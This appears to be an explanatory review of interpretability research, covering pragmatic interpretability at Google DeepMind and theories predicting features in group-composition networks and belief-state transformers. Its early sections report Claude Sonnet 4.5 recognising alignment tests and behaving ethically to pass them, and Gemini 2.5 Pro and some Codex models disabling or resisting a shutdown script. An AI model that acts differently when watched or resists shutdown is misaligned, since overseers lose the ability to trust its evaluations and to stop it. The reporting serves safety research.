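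Along the way, they noticed a pattern that wasn't in the paper, in which Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" kept appearing in the lens at the end of ambiguous sentences, crossword clues and even gibberish. When the researchers steered against these tokens, Qwen more often failed to recognize what kind of text it was reading. It usually explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but in one example with steering it recommended eggs as a nutritious breakfast. Nanda calls the finding preliminary, and steering can damage a model in ways that look like evidence. But nobody had been looking for a feature that means "this sentence needs interpreting", and the researchers found it almost as soon as they had a new tool.

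### Judging methods by tasks

Although Nanda admires discoveries of this kind, his own team no longer aims to reverse-engineer neural networks in full, having been disappointed by how little progress anyone had made. Nanda (2025) presented the change in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now begins each focused project with a "North Star", a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. The researchers then choose a *proxy task*, which they can measure on today's models. A good proxy task is one where success would persuade them that they were closer to the goal.

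Their main example comes from Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 took them, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped unexpectedly to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the rate dropped because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. The tests no longer showed how it would behave when it didn't recognise a test.

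Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this using a *steering vector*. To make one, a researcher takes a contrastive pair of prompts, which differ mainly in one concept (here, being in a test), and subtracts the activations on one from the activations on the other. Subtracting a multiple of this vector while the model runs should make the model less inclined to treat its situation as a test. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts.

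Lindsey's team had only a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the single pair, despite years of work on them, and Google DeepMind says it would have predicted the opposite a year earlier. Nobody needed a theory of how language models represent tests, and nobody needed one to detect the planted backdoor either.

The DeepMind team cautions that the model may never have misbehaved without steering, and that the 8% may have come from some concept related to misbehaviour in the vector. The team doubts that this happened but says researchers should check for it. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with "fake" and "fictional" supports the same conclusion as the steering result, but Nanda is wary of it for a similar reason. Removing those words from the activations may simply stop the model from saying them, and what a model says affects what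 it does next.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even when it doesn't involve looking inside the model. In one of its investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They stopped there because they didn't need a more elaborate method. The fix may not work for every model, because another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

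### Why the team cut back on sparse autoencoders

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to make any activation readable. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but it was never likely. Although the scores improved, nobody could tell from a smaller error what the autoencoder was good for.

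Google DeepMind's team says it learned far more once it turned to tasks. It had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at *unlearning*, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team mentions a counterexample in which they seemed to make better detectors of personal information, but they did worse even there when the text was only in English. They were, however, good for finding things researchers hadn't thought of, such as entity recognition and, in one experiment, a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. The team concluded that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it. It reduced its work on autoencoders because they didn't seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's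 effort.

The pragmatists therefore disagree with anyone who values a catalogue of features for its own sake. Suppose a researcher finds an SAE feature that affects the model's behaviour and seems, from the text that activates it, to represent awareness of being tested. Google DeepMind considers this weaker evidence than showing that a vector made from prompts about testing increases blackmail. The team would not count a million well-labelled features as progress until somebody used them. In its view, even entity recognition mattered more for showing that autoencoders can discover things than for what it revealed about hallucination.

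### Theory on the same terms

The pragmatists would hold a predictive theory to the same standard. They say they would be delighted if singular learning theory or complete reverse-engineering produced a method that demonstrably worked on an important task, however complicated the method was. They object to long projects with no checks along the way. Google DeepMind compares basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark".

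A theorist could meet part of this standard without building a tool, since a proxy task may be as simple as testing a falsifiable prediction. But the team doesn't want researchers to state their results purely in interpretability terms. If a theorist predicted that the months would lie on a circle and they did, a sceptic at DeepMind could still ask what the circle lets anyone do. She would find the prediction more interesting if it implied that some intervention on the circle would change the model's answers, and more interesting still if the same theory worked for a feature that matters to safety.

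The team also accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration. Its members disagree about how much to prioritise this work, but they think some fraction of the field should do it. They expect too many researchers to choose it anyway, because they enjoy it most. They advise exploring for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then looking for a task that would show whether the insight is real. The team says there is more reason to prefer foundational science if you think advanced AI will look nothing like today's language models, although it would be hard to know which results would carry over.

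In one example of this approach, researchers compared a reasoning model, which has extra training to think through problems at length, with the model it came from. They noticed that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. This suggested that the original model could already backtrack but was bad at doing so at the right times. The researchers then devised a test that nobody had planned in advance. They let the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

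Lindsey relies even less on tasks chosen in advance. He finds them useful at the end of a project but not particularly helpful during it. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 began with someone wondering what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Aiming for a higher misalignment rate would have ruined the experiment, because they were trying to measure that rate. So the pragmatists' best example shows that a simple method can be enough, but it is weaker evidence for choosing the task first. Google DeepMind accepts that Lindsey's approach works for his team, but attributes this to excellent judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

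### Newton's theory of change

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher and philosopher who had resigned from OpenAI, made the most direct objection to the pragmatists in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. Ngo thinks that asking how research will pay off steers people away from important discoveries. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, while considering only plans that would work within ten years. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives more recent grounds for caution. Language generation was once a niche topic in AI and now practically defines the field, and reinforcement learning went from deeply unfashionable to the most popular topic almost overnight in 2022.

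These examples are good evidence that people can't always tell in advance what research will be useful, but they are less help in deciding which theory to work on. Newton also spent decades on alchemy, presumably with the same curiosity, and got very little out of it. And people could test mechanics and evolution before either had a practical application, because both explained existing observations and predicted new ones. A theory of features could also be proved wrong long before anyone knew whether it was useful, so a theorist can accept the pragmatists' demand for feedback while rejecting their demand for a plan.

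Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team credits with being right about many of its points before it was, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. Ngo clarified that he didn't think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He worries that engineering fixes for misalignment work only if people get lucky, whereas a scientific approach could let them know in advance that a solution will work. Another commenter pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries people. Ngo and Shah differ mostly in how much they trust partial fixes. Someone who expects several imperfect safeguards to reduce the risk substantially will want more steering experiments now, even if nobody can fully explain them.

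*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different problem, that a researcher can improve a score without understanding the model any better. For example, a tool that explains activations in words might report that a model was reasoning about being evaluated when nothing in the activations encodes this. The researcher would then be monitoring thoughts the model didn't have. The post grants that such tools may be useful, but asks researchers to be honest about whether they are trying to understand the model or improve the score.

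Google DeepMind recognizes that this can happen. Its example is a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. Its remedy is to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without achieving the real goal, and some of its tasks test understanding directly. But it classes the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as a use of the model's internals for control, not as interpretability, which leaves the experiment open to the objection. A measured rate of 8% could reflect how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it no longer treats the situation as a possible test, or the vector itself could have partly caused it. Trying other vectors would help distinguish these explanations, but only because it would help establish what the first vector represents.

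## Features derived from group structure

Theorists have come closest to predicting features exactly in small networks that learn modular addition (adding hours on a clock face, for example) or similar operations. These networks have no practical use, but theorists know everything about their data, which they don't for text, and can compare a derivation with the trained network neuron by neuron.

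### From clocks to groups

Addition modulo 5 works like a clock with five hours, so 3 + 4 = 2. The numbers 0 to 4 form a *group* under this operation. This means that adding any two of them gives one of the five, the bracketing of a longer sum makes no difference, adding 0 changes nothing, and every number has an inverse that undoes it, as adding 2 undoes adding 3.

The elements of a group can also be actions. The six rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle form a group called $D_3$, and the 120 ways of rearranging five cards form one called $S_5$. In both groups, the order of the actions matters. For example, turning a triangle and then flipping it usually gives a different result from flipping it and then turning it.

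In the *group composition task*, a network receives two elements of a group and has to name their product, which on a clock is their sum. In the simplest version each element is just a label, encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1, so nothing tells the network that 3 comes after 2. Most of the theory concerns networks with one hidden layer of neurons that square their input. Given elements *a* and *b*, such a neuron adds

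$$(u_a + v_b)^2\, w_c$$

to the score of each possible answer *c*. The lists *u*, *v* and *w* are the neuron's weights, with one number for each element of the group. The network adds up the scores from all its neurons, and the answer with the highest total wins.

### Representations as generalised frequencies

One way to solve the task is to put the numbers back on a circle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* on a clock with *p* hours becomes a rotation by the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. On the five-hour clock, each hour is 72 degrees at frequency 1 and 144 degrees at frequency 2. Frequencies 3 and 4 are the same two run backwards, so there are only two to choose from. Rotating by *a*'s angle and then by *b*'s gives the angle for *a* + *b*, and a network can score each candidate answer by

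$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

which is 1 when *c* is correct and lower otherwise. At frequency 1 on the five-hour clock, the answers that are one hour out score 0.31 and the others −0.81.

Multiplying two rotation matrices has the same effect as adding two clock numbers. More generally, a *representation* assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. It is *irreducible* if it cannot be split into smaller representations. For a clock, the irreducible representations are the frequencies. Multiplying single numbers gives the same result in either order, so groups in which order matters also need larger matrices. $D_3$ has three irreducible representations: a trivial one that sends everything to 1, a "sign" representation that sends rotations to +1 and reflections to −1, and one made of the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate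 and reflect the triangle. $S_5$ has seven, ranging from single numbers to 6 × 6 matrices.

Any list of numbers indexed by a group's elements is a sum of pieces, one for each irreducible representation, just as a sound is a sum of pure tones. The Fourier transform measures how much of each piece the list contains, so applying it to any neuron's weights shows which representations the neuron uses.

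Researchers found features that reflect group structure in trained networks before anyone had derived which features to expect. Nanda and colleagues found Fourier frequencies in a transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) then reported irreducible representations in networks trained on other groups and identified the frequencies as a special case. Theorists wanted to explain why training produces these representations.

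### The widest margin

Many settings of the weights solve modular addition, including some in which no neuron has a clear frequency. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue that training avoids these because their *margin* is too small. A network's margin on one question is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the best wrong answer, and its overall margin is the smallest of these over all questions. Because larger weights alone can increase the margin, the comparison is between networks whose weights have the same total size. By an earlier theorem, if training penalizes large weights and finds the best possible solution, the margin approaches its maximum as the penalty shrinks to zero.

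It remains to work out what a network with the largest margin looks like. Averaged over all questions, a single neuron's contribution to the margin is proportional to

$$\sum_{j\neq 0} \hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j)$$

where $\hat u(j)$ is the amount of frequency *j* in the weights *u*. Each term multiplies three amplitudes together, while the limit on size applies to the sum of their squares. Suppose a neuron puts its whole budget into one frequency, with amplitude 1. Its contribution is 1³ = 1. If it splits the budget evenly between two frequencies, each amplitude is 0.71 and the contribution is 0.71³ + 0.71³, or about 0.71. Specialising is better.

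The network as a whole separates the correct answer from wrong ones more clearly when it uses many frequencies. In arithmetic modulo 113, a network that uses only frequency 1 gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the neighbouring answers 0.998. If it adds up all 56 frequencies, the correct answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −0.5.

Morwani and colleagues study networks with at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons, for any prime *p* above 2. They prove that in every such network with the largest margin, each neuron's three lists of weights are cosine waves of a single frequency, the phases of the two input waves add up to the phase of the output wave, and at least one neuron uses each frequency. They prove the equivalent for some other groups, including $S_5$. For groups that fail a technical condition, each neuron still uses only one representation, but the network as a whole may not use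 every representation.

The theorem describes the best possible weights but doesn't prove that gradient descent finds them. It also uses an unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the neurons' cubed lengths. When Morwani and colleagues trained squaring networks on addition modulo 71 with this measure as the penalty, nearly every neuron ended with all its energy in one frequency, every frequency appeared, and the margin approached the predicted value. The proof doesn't cover the more common ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs) with an ordinary penalty, but the prediction was still nearly right for them, with the strongest frequency holding about 90% of a neuron's energy.

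### One representation at a time

A theory of the largest margin describes the end of training. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) derives the order in which features form during training. The networks it studies start with weights extremely close to zero, so every neuron is at first dormant, meaning that it has almost no effect on the output. Each dormant neuron slowly turns towards the direction that would most reduce the remaining error. When a neuron is well aligned, it grows suddenly and the error drops. The other dormant neurons then turn towards directions that reduce the error that is left. The error therefore stays nearly flat for long stretches between sudden drops.

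Marchetti and colleagues also let the theorist choose how to present the group to the network. She picks one list of numbers, *x*, to encode the identity element, and the group's own action rearranges the list to encode the others. On a clock, this just means rotating the list by the right number of places. The network has to output the encoding of the answer. For a sequence of *k* elements, the representation ρ that it learns next is the one, among those it hasn't yet learned, with the highest value of

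$$\frac{\lVert \hat x[\rho]\rVert^{\,k+1}}{(C_\rho\, n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}$$

Here $\lVert \hat x[\rho]\rVert$ is the strength of ρ in the encoding, $n_\rho$ is the size of its matrices, and $C_\rho$ is 1 if the representation is real and 2 if it is complex. The network learns strong representations before weak ones and, other things being equal, small ones before large ones.

The derivation assumes that the encoding sums to zero, that no two representations tie, and that neurons stay with their representation while the error drops. Marchetti and colleagues prove the last assumption only for part of the network's computation, but in their experiments it held approximately, and more closely with smaller starting weights.

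### An example with five numbers

The rule is simple enough to apply by hand. Suppose that a network is learning to add two numbers modulo 5, and that the theorist encodes 0 as (2, 0, −1, −1, 0). Rotating the list by one place gives (0, −1, −1, 0, 2) for the number 1, and so on. Because the list is symmetric, its strength at frequency *j* is

$$\hat x(j) = 2 - 2\cos\!\left(\frac{4\pi j}{5}\right)$$

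which is 3.62 at frequency 1 and 1.38 at frequency 2. The Fourier energies are the squares of these, 13.09 and 1.91. For two numbers on a clock, the rule gives 3.62³/√2 ≈ 33.5 for frequency 1 and 1.38³/√2 ≈ 1.9 for frequency 2, so the network should learn frequency 1 first.

Marchetti and colleagues' theorems also give the height of each step. Before the network learns anything, the loss is half the sum of the squared values in the encoding, which is 3. Learning a frequency on this clock lowers the loss by one fifth of that frequency's energy. The loss should therefore fall from 3 to 0.38 and then to 0, and twelve neurons are enough to reach 0.

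| Encoding of 0 | Energy at frequency 1 | Energy at frequency 2 | Predicted order | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, −1, −1, 0) | 13.09 | 1.91 | 1, then 2 | 3, 0.38, 0 |
| (2, −1, 0, 0, −1) | 1.91 | 13.09 | 2, then 1 | 3, 0.38, 0 |
| (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2) | 1 | 1 | none (a tie) | no clear steps |

The second encoding contains the same five numbers as the first in a different order, which reverses the prediction. Training two very small networks could refute this. The last encoding is the plain label with its average subtracted. It contains every frequency at equal strength, so the rule does not predict which one the network learns first.

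When Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on several groups, the representations appeared one at a time in the predicted order. They chose encodings that would make the steps easy to see, since a network tends to learn representations of similar strength together and may never learn very weak ones. In another experiment they gave $D_3$ plain labels, so that only the size of the matrices distinguished the sign representation from the 2 × 2 one. The 2 × 2 representation's score is 71% of the sign's for sequences of two and 25% for sequences of five, so the delay between them should grow with sequence length. The delay did grow, but the researchers also changed the starting weights for each length, so sequence length may not be the only cause.

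The experiments also included neurons that the proof doesn't cover. ReLU networks learned representations in a similar order. Networks of tanh neurons, which have an S-shaped response, seemed to learn several representations at once when they had to combine two elements. The theory explains this difference quite well, because it relies on neurons multiplying their two inputs. That requires a squared term, and tanh has no squared term near zero.

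### What breaks the tie

Most of the earlier experiments used plain labels, which leave the order undetermined in clock arithmetic. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice then depends on each neuron's random starting weights.

They split training into two stages. In the first, the scale of the network's output stays small and fixed, and only the directions of the weights change. Since all the scores stay close to zero, the loss simplifies, and each neuron evolves independently. It climbs an energy function made of the same kind of triple products as in Morwani et al.'s argument. He et al. classify every point where a neuron could come to rest and show that, for any finite group, a random start leads with probability one to a neuron that uses a single irreducible representation (together with its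 mirror image, if it is complex). The second stage only increases the scale, which raises the probabilities the network assigns to its answers.

They compare the choice of representation to a lottery. Each neuron starts with a small amount of every representation. If the phases are already aligned, the representation with the largest starting amplitude grows exponentially further ahead of the others and wins. On a clock with an odd number of hours, every frequency is equally likely to win, so a wide enough network ends up with all of them in equal shares.

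He and colleagues can also derive how such a network adds. The neurons' errors cancel out, except for two small ones that raise the scores of wrong answers, but the correct answer always scores highest. For 1 + 3 modulo 5, the correct answer, 4, in effect scores two, while 2 (from 1 + 1) and 1 (from 3 + 3) score one each.

In their experiments, a network of 1,024 neurons learning addition modulo 15 used all the frequencies about equally. They also trained a network on a group of 21 elements in which the order of combining elements matters. Its twenty strongest neurons had each come to use a single representation, and it answered every question correctly. The proof still has a gap, because the theorem describes training on the simplified loss for an unlimited time, whereas He and colleagues show that real training stays close to this only for a limited time.

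In networks trained on the rearrangements of four cards, neurons ended up with large representations more often than small ones, even though a neuron can reach a higher energy with a small one. He et al. attribute this to the random starting weights, which on average contain more of a large representation because it has more entries. This seems to contradict Marchetti et al., whose rule favours small representations, but both could be right if most neurons head for large representations while a few find a small one, reach a higher energy, and grow first. The theorem of Marchetti et al. identifies the best direction for a dormant neuron but doesn't prove that every neuron finds it.

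### Networks that use only a few

The theorems seem to conflict with some of the networks they were meant to explain. The group $S_5$ has six representations besides the trivial one, and according to Morwani and colleagues' theorem, the best network uses all six. Chughtai and colleagues analyzed a ReLU network trained on $S_5$ that used only two, the sign representation and a 4 × 4 one called the standard representation. Together these explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers kept only this part of the scores, the loss on new questions fell by 70%, so the rest seems to have been mostly noise.

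The two results are compatible, because a network can answer every question correctly without having the largest margin. It needs just one representation that gives every element a different matrix. In addition modulo 113, for example, a single frequency always gives the correct answer the highest score, though by a very small margin. More representations widen the margin, but a network may not learn them if training ends before it reaches the optimum. Chughtai and colleagues' network also used different neurons from those in the theorem, and it was trained on only part of the multiplication table. None of these papers determines which difference matters.

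The partial table may be the most important difference. Morwani, Marchetti, He and their colleagues all analyse networks that see every possible question during training, which leaves no new questions to test them on. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on part of the $S_5$ table with fifty random seeds, and the networks consistently *grokked*. They memorised their training questions early, then much later suddenly began to answer the others correctly. He and colleagues list a rigorous account of grokking as an open problem.

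The random seed also affected which representations a network learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a family of possible features but that each network's selection from it is more or less arbitrary. Marchetti and colleagues think the selection is more regular, with small representations coming first, and that this is hard to see when the sequences have only two elements. The lottery described by He and colleagues makes the variation between seeds easy to understand. For plain labels on a clock, a theorist can predict the family of features and their proportions in a wide network, but she needs a particular neuron's starting weights to predict what it will do.

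### Two readings of similar networks

Researchers who examined these trained networks also disagreed about what they saw. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network turns *a* and *b* into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. As evidence, they found these matrices in the activations and showed that removing them made performance collapse.

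For networks trained on similar tasks, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an explanation that involves no matrix multiplication. A *coset* is the set of elements produced by combining a fixed element with every member of a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, the 24 rearrangements of five cards that move the first card to third place form a coset. If a neuron detects that the first rearrangement belongs to this coset and that the second moves whichever card is in third place to fifth, then doing one after the other must move the first card to fifth place. With enough facts of this kind, a network can compute the whole product.

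Both groups may have described the same weights. Whether a rearrangement moves the first card to third place can be written as 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the 4 × 4 matrix of the standard representation by a suitable vector on each side gives this number, apart from a constant. A researcher who applies the Fourier transform to a neuron that computes this number will see the standard representation, and one who lists the inputs that activate the neuron will see a coset.

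Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both earlier accounts missed much of the internal structure, and offer one that combines them. They tested their account by using it to construct *compact proofs*, which guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without checking every input. An explanation that leaves out something important will usually give a weak guarantee or none. They found strong evidence for their account in a large fraction of the networks, and many of the networks where the proofs failed turned out not to fit the account.

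Theoretical work by He and colleagues supports the combined account. They prove that the matrix describing each neuron's weights has *rank one*, meaning that it is the product of two vectors. Such a neuron reads one number from a representation, as in the card example, and no single neuron handles a whole matrix. Marchetti and colleagues remark that the same property in their own construction is essentially equivalent to Wu and colleagues' main claim. The proof applies to squaring neurons, but Chughtai and colleagues' networks used ReLU, so it cannot show what those networks were doing.

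The dispute should worry anyone who relies on inspection alone. Chughtai and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer, trained on a task they understood completely, and had several independent kinds of evidence, including successful interventions. Other researchers still found that their explanation left out much of the structure.

### How much of this was prediction

The central result is a retrodiction, since Morwani and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of what Nanda, Chughtai and their colleagues had already observed. The paper by He and colleagues describes the rank-one structure as new, but if that structure is equivalent to Wu and colleagues' claim, researchers had already found it by inspecting networks too.

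The order of learning is a better candidate for a real prediction. Marchetti and colleagues' rule applies to any encoding that meets their conditions, including encodings nobody has used, and it could easily have been wrong. The prediction is also unconditional, unlike the one about the circle of months. The theorist derives that the features will form, what they will be, and the order in which the network will learn them. She also knows what they mean, because she started from the group. Researchers can therefore use such networks to check whether an interpretability tool finds the right features.

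These results depend on the theorist knowing the complete, error-free table of correct answers and a symmetry that governs every entry. Even then, the theorems about training cover only networks with a single hidden layer, which need many more neurons as the number of inputs grows. In Marchetti and colleagues' construction, adding two numbers modulo 5 takes twelve neurons, while adding ten takes 11,264.

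A *recurrent* network, which reads its inputs one at a time and updates a running result, could do the longer sum without getting larger. Marchetti and colleagues construct weights that would do this, using the same irreducible representations. They don't prove that training would find these weights. Some of the recurrent networks they trained learned the representations one at a time, and the connections between neurons mostly stayed within a single representation, as in the construction. They call this partial evidence.

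## Features predicted from the process that generates the data

The same words can continue in many ways, so text has no table of correct answers like the one behind the group results. Shai and Riechers's computational mechanics starts instead from a random source whose probabilities the theorist knows.

### Hidden states and belief states

A *hidden Markov model* is a simple random process that generates tokens. It is always in one of several states, which an observer can't see. At each step it moves to a state (possibly the same one) and emits a token, with probabilities that depend only on the state it was in. The observer's *belief state* is the list of probabilities she should assign to the hidden states, given the tokens she has seen.

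Call this list η. For each token *x*, let $T^{(x)}$ be a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a source in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. When the observer sees *x*, Bayes' rule gives her new belief state:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

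The standard example is *Mess3*, a source with three states and three tokens, A, B and C. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a version that stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matching its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

Suppose the observer sees A and then B. She starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state, and A changes this to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The state may change before the next letter, so the probability of state 1 becomes 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and each of the others becomes 0.11375. She then multiplies each by the probability of B in that state, which gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. Dividing these by their sum, 0.163, gives her new belief state.

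| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The last two rows contain the same letters in a different order, so an observer who only counted letters would lose information. After A and B, the belief state implies that the next letter is A with probability 0.35, B with probability 0.50 and C with probability 0.15.

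### A fractal calculated in advance

Three probabilities that sum to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle with one corner for each state. Each new letter moves the observer's point towards that letter's corner. The belief states that follow an A therefore form a shrunken, distorted copy of the whole set, as do those that follow a B or a C. Each copy contains three smaller copies, and so on. The result is a fractal that anyone can draw from the source's probabilities alone.

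In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences. It had four layers, 64 activations at each position and a window of ten tokens. They ran it on every possible sequence and calculated the correct belief state *b* for each. Then they used ordinary linear regression to find the matrix *W* and the constants *c* that best recovered the beliefs from the activations *a*:

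$$b \approx W a + c$$

The regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional activation space where the points formed the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, so a point's position was typically off by about 0.02.

Regression on 64 numbers might produce a convincing picture by accident, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and used it to plot the other 80%. When they shuffled the same belief states among the inputs, the regression put every input near the centre of the triangle.

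Mess3 is a fairly easy test in one respect, because the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief state exactly. Any network that predicts the next letter well must therefore have the belief state in its last layer in some form. A second source, RRXOR, repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. An observer who doesn't know where each group of three begins can be in any of 36 belief states. Many of these imply the same probabilities for the next bit, so those probabilities don't determine the belief state.

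The transformer represented these states differently. Distances between the correct belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-bit probabilities accounted for only 31%. But Shai and colleagues could not find the geometry in the final layer or any other single layer, only in a regression on the activations of all the layers together. That test is easier to pass because the regression has several times as many inputs. The theory does allow the final layer to lose distinctions that no longer affect the next token.

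Unlike most of the group results, this was a prediction in the full sense. The calculation has no settings that a theorist could adjust to fit a trained network, and Sarah Marzen, who co-wrote the paper, had already published on Mess3 with Jim Crutchfield in 2017. But infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences, so the prediction concerns only the smallest of them. The theory also doesn't imply that the representation will be linear, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly without a linear representation.

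The larger limitation is that the researchers had written the source themselves, so they knew every probability in it and could calculate the belief states. Nobody knows the corresponding probabilities for natural text.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A regression on a network's activations can recover information that the network never uses. Even an untrained network's activations carry much information about its input. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences of eight tokens from pairs of linked sources. In one arrangement, a linear probe explained at least 83% of the variation in the belief states before training. Training raised this to at least 99.8%, so the network had learned something, but the high starting point makes a good fit alone weak evidence. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), a benchmark for methods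 for finding hidden states in transformers, also includes an untrained network for comparison.

Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown only that the belief states were present in the network. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the same trained Mess3 network used them. They chose a target belief state, then made the smallest change to the activations that would make the probe decode that state. If the network uses what the probe decodes, its next-letter probabilities should change to those that the target belief implies.

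An ordinary regression probe recovered the belief states very accurately, but editing the activations along its directions barely changed the output. Emneby and colleagues then fitted a *ridge* probe, which adds a penalty for large weights.

| Probe | Error in reading beliefs | Error in output after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |

The ridge probe was about forty times worse than the ordinary probe at reading the beliefs but about a hundred times better at changing them. For comparison, the researchers also searched directly for the plane whose edits had the most accurate effect on the output. The ordinary probe's plane was at 89.8 degrees to that plane, and the ridge probe's was at 28.9 degrees.

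The formula for the probe's weights explains the failure. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance of the activations} + \lambda/n}$$

where *n* is the number of examples and λ sets the size of the penalty, which is zero for ordinary regression. Suppose the activations hardly vary along one direction, with a variance of 10⁻⁸, and have a tiny covariance of 10⁻⁶ with the belief. Ordinary regression gives this direction a weight of 100. A direction with a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of only 0.1. If λ/*n* is 0.001, the first weight falls to 0.001 and the second hardly changes. The ordinary probe had found a very faint trace of the belief states in directions that had almost no effect on the output.

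So the objection was right about the original probe, but the network does use a representation of the belief state. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty that gave the best results after editing, which somewhat inflates the ridge score, but the gap is far too large for this to explain it. A more serious limitation is that they edited the activations after the last layer, where the only remaining step is to turn them into probabilities for the next letter. The experiment therefore shows that the output depends on the belief state, but it can't show that the network updates one belief state to get the next.

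The same difference between probes appeared in the language model Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of named people. Editing along the ordinary probe's direction was no more useful than doing nothing, while editing along the ridge probe's direction roughly halved the error.

### How attention changes the prediction

Bayesian updating is sequential, since each belief state depends on the one before. An attention layer instead processes all the tokens at once, adding up one vector for each token so far, with each vector multiplied by a weight that can't be negative. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked what a single layer would do under this restriction.

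Their answer is that each token corrects the starting belief independently of all the others, and that attention adds up the corrections. With π for the starting belief and $S_d$ for the hidden state at position *d*, the *constrained belief* is

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\right]$$

where $z_s$ is the token at position *s*.

In one of the Mess3 sources they studied, the state stays the same with probability 0.7 and emits its own letter with probability 0.6. Seeing A alone raises the probability of state 1 from 0.33 to 0.60, a correction of +0.27. One step later the source may have moved, so only 55% of the correction remains. If the next letter is B, adding B's correction to what remains of A's gives a constrained belief of (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), while the full Bayesian belief is (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The two are close, but over all possible sequences the small differences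 produce a visibly different fractal.

Piotrowski and colleagues found this second fractal in the activations after attention. The rest of the layer, which works on each position separately, then transformed it into the fractal of true belief states. They also derived that if the source moves to each of the other states with probability *x*, the attention weight on a token *n* places back is proportional to (1 − 3*x*)ⁿ. For the source above, *x* is 0.15, so the weights shrink by 45% with each step back. The trained network's weights followed this pattern closely and hardly depended on which letters had appeared.

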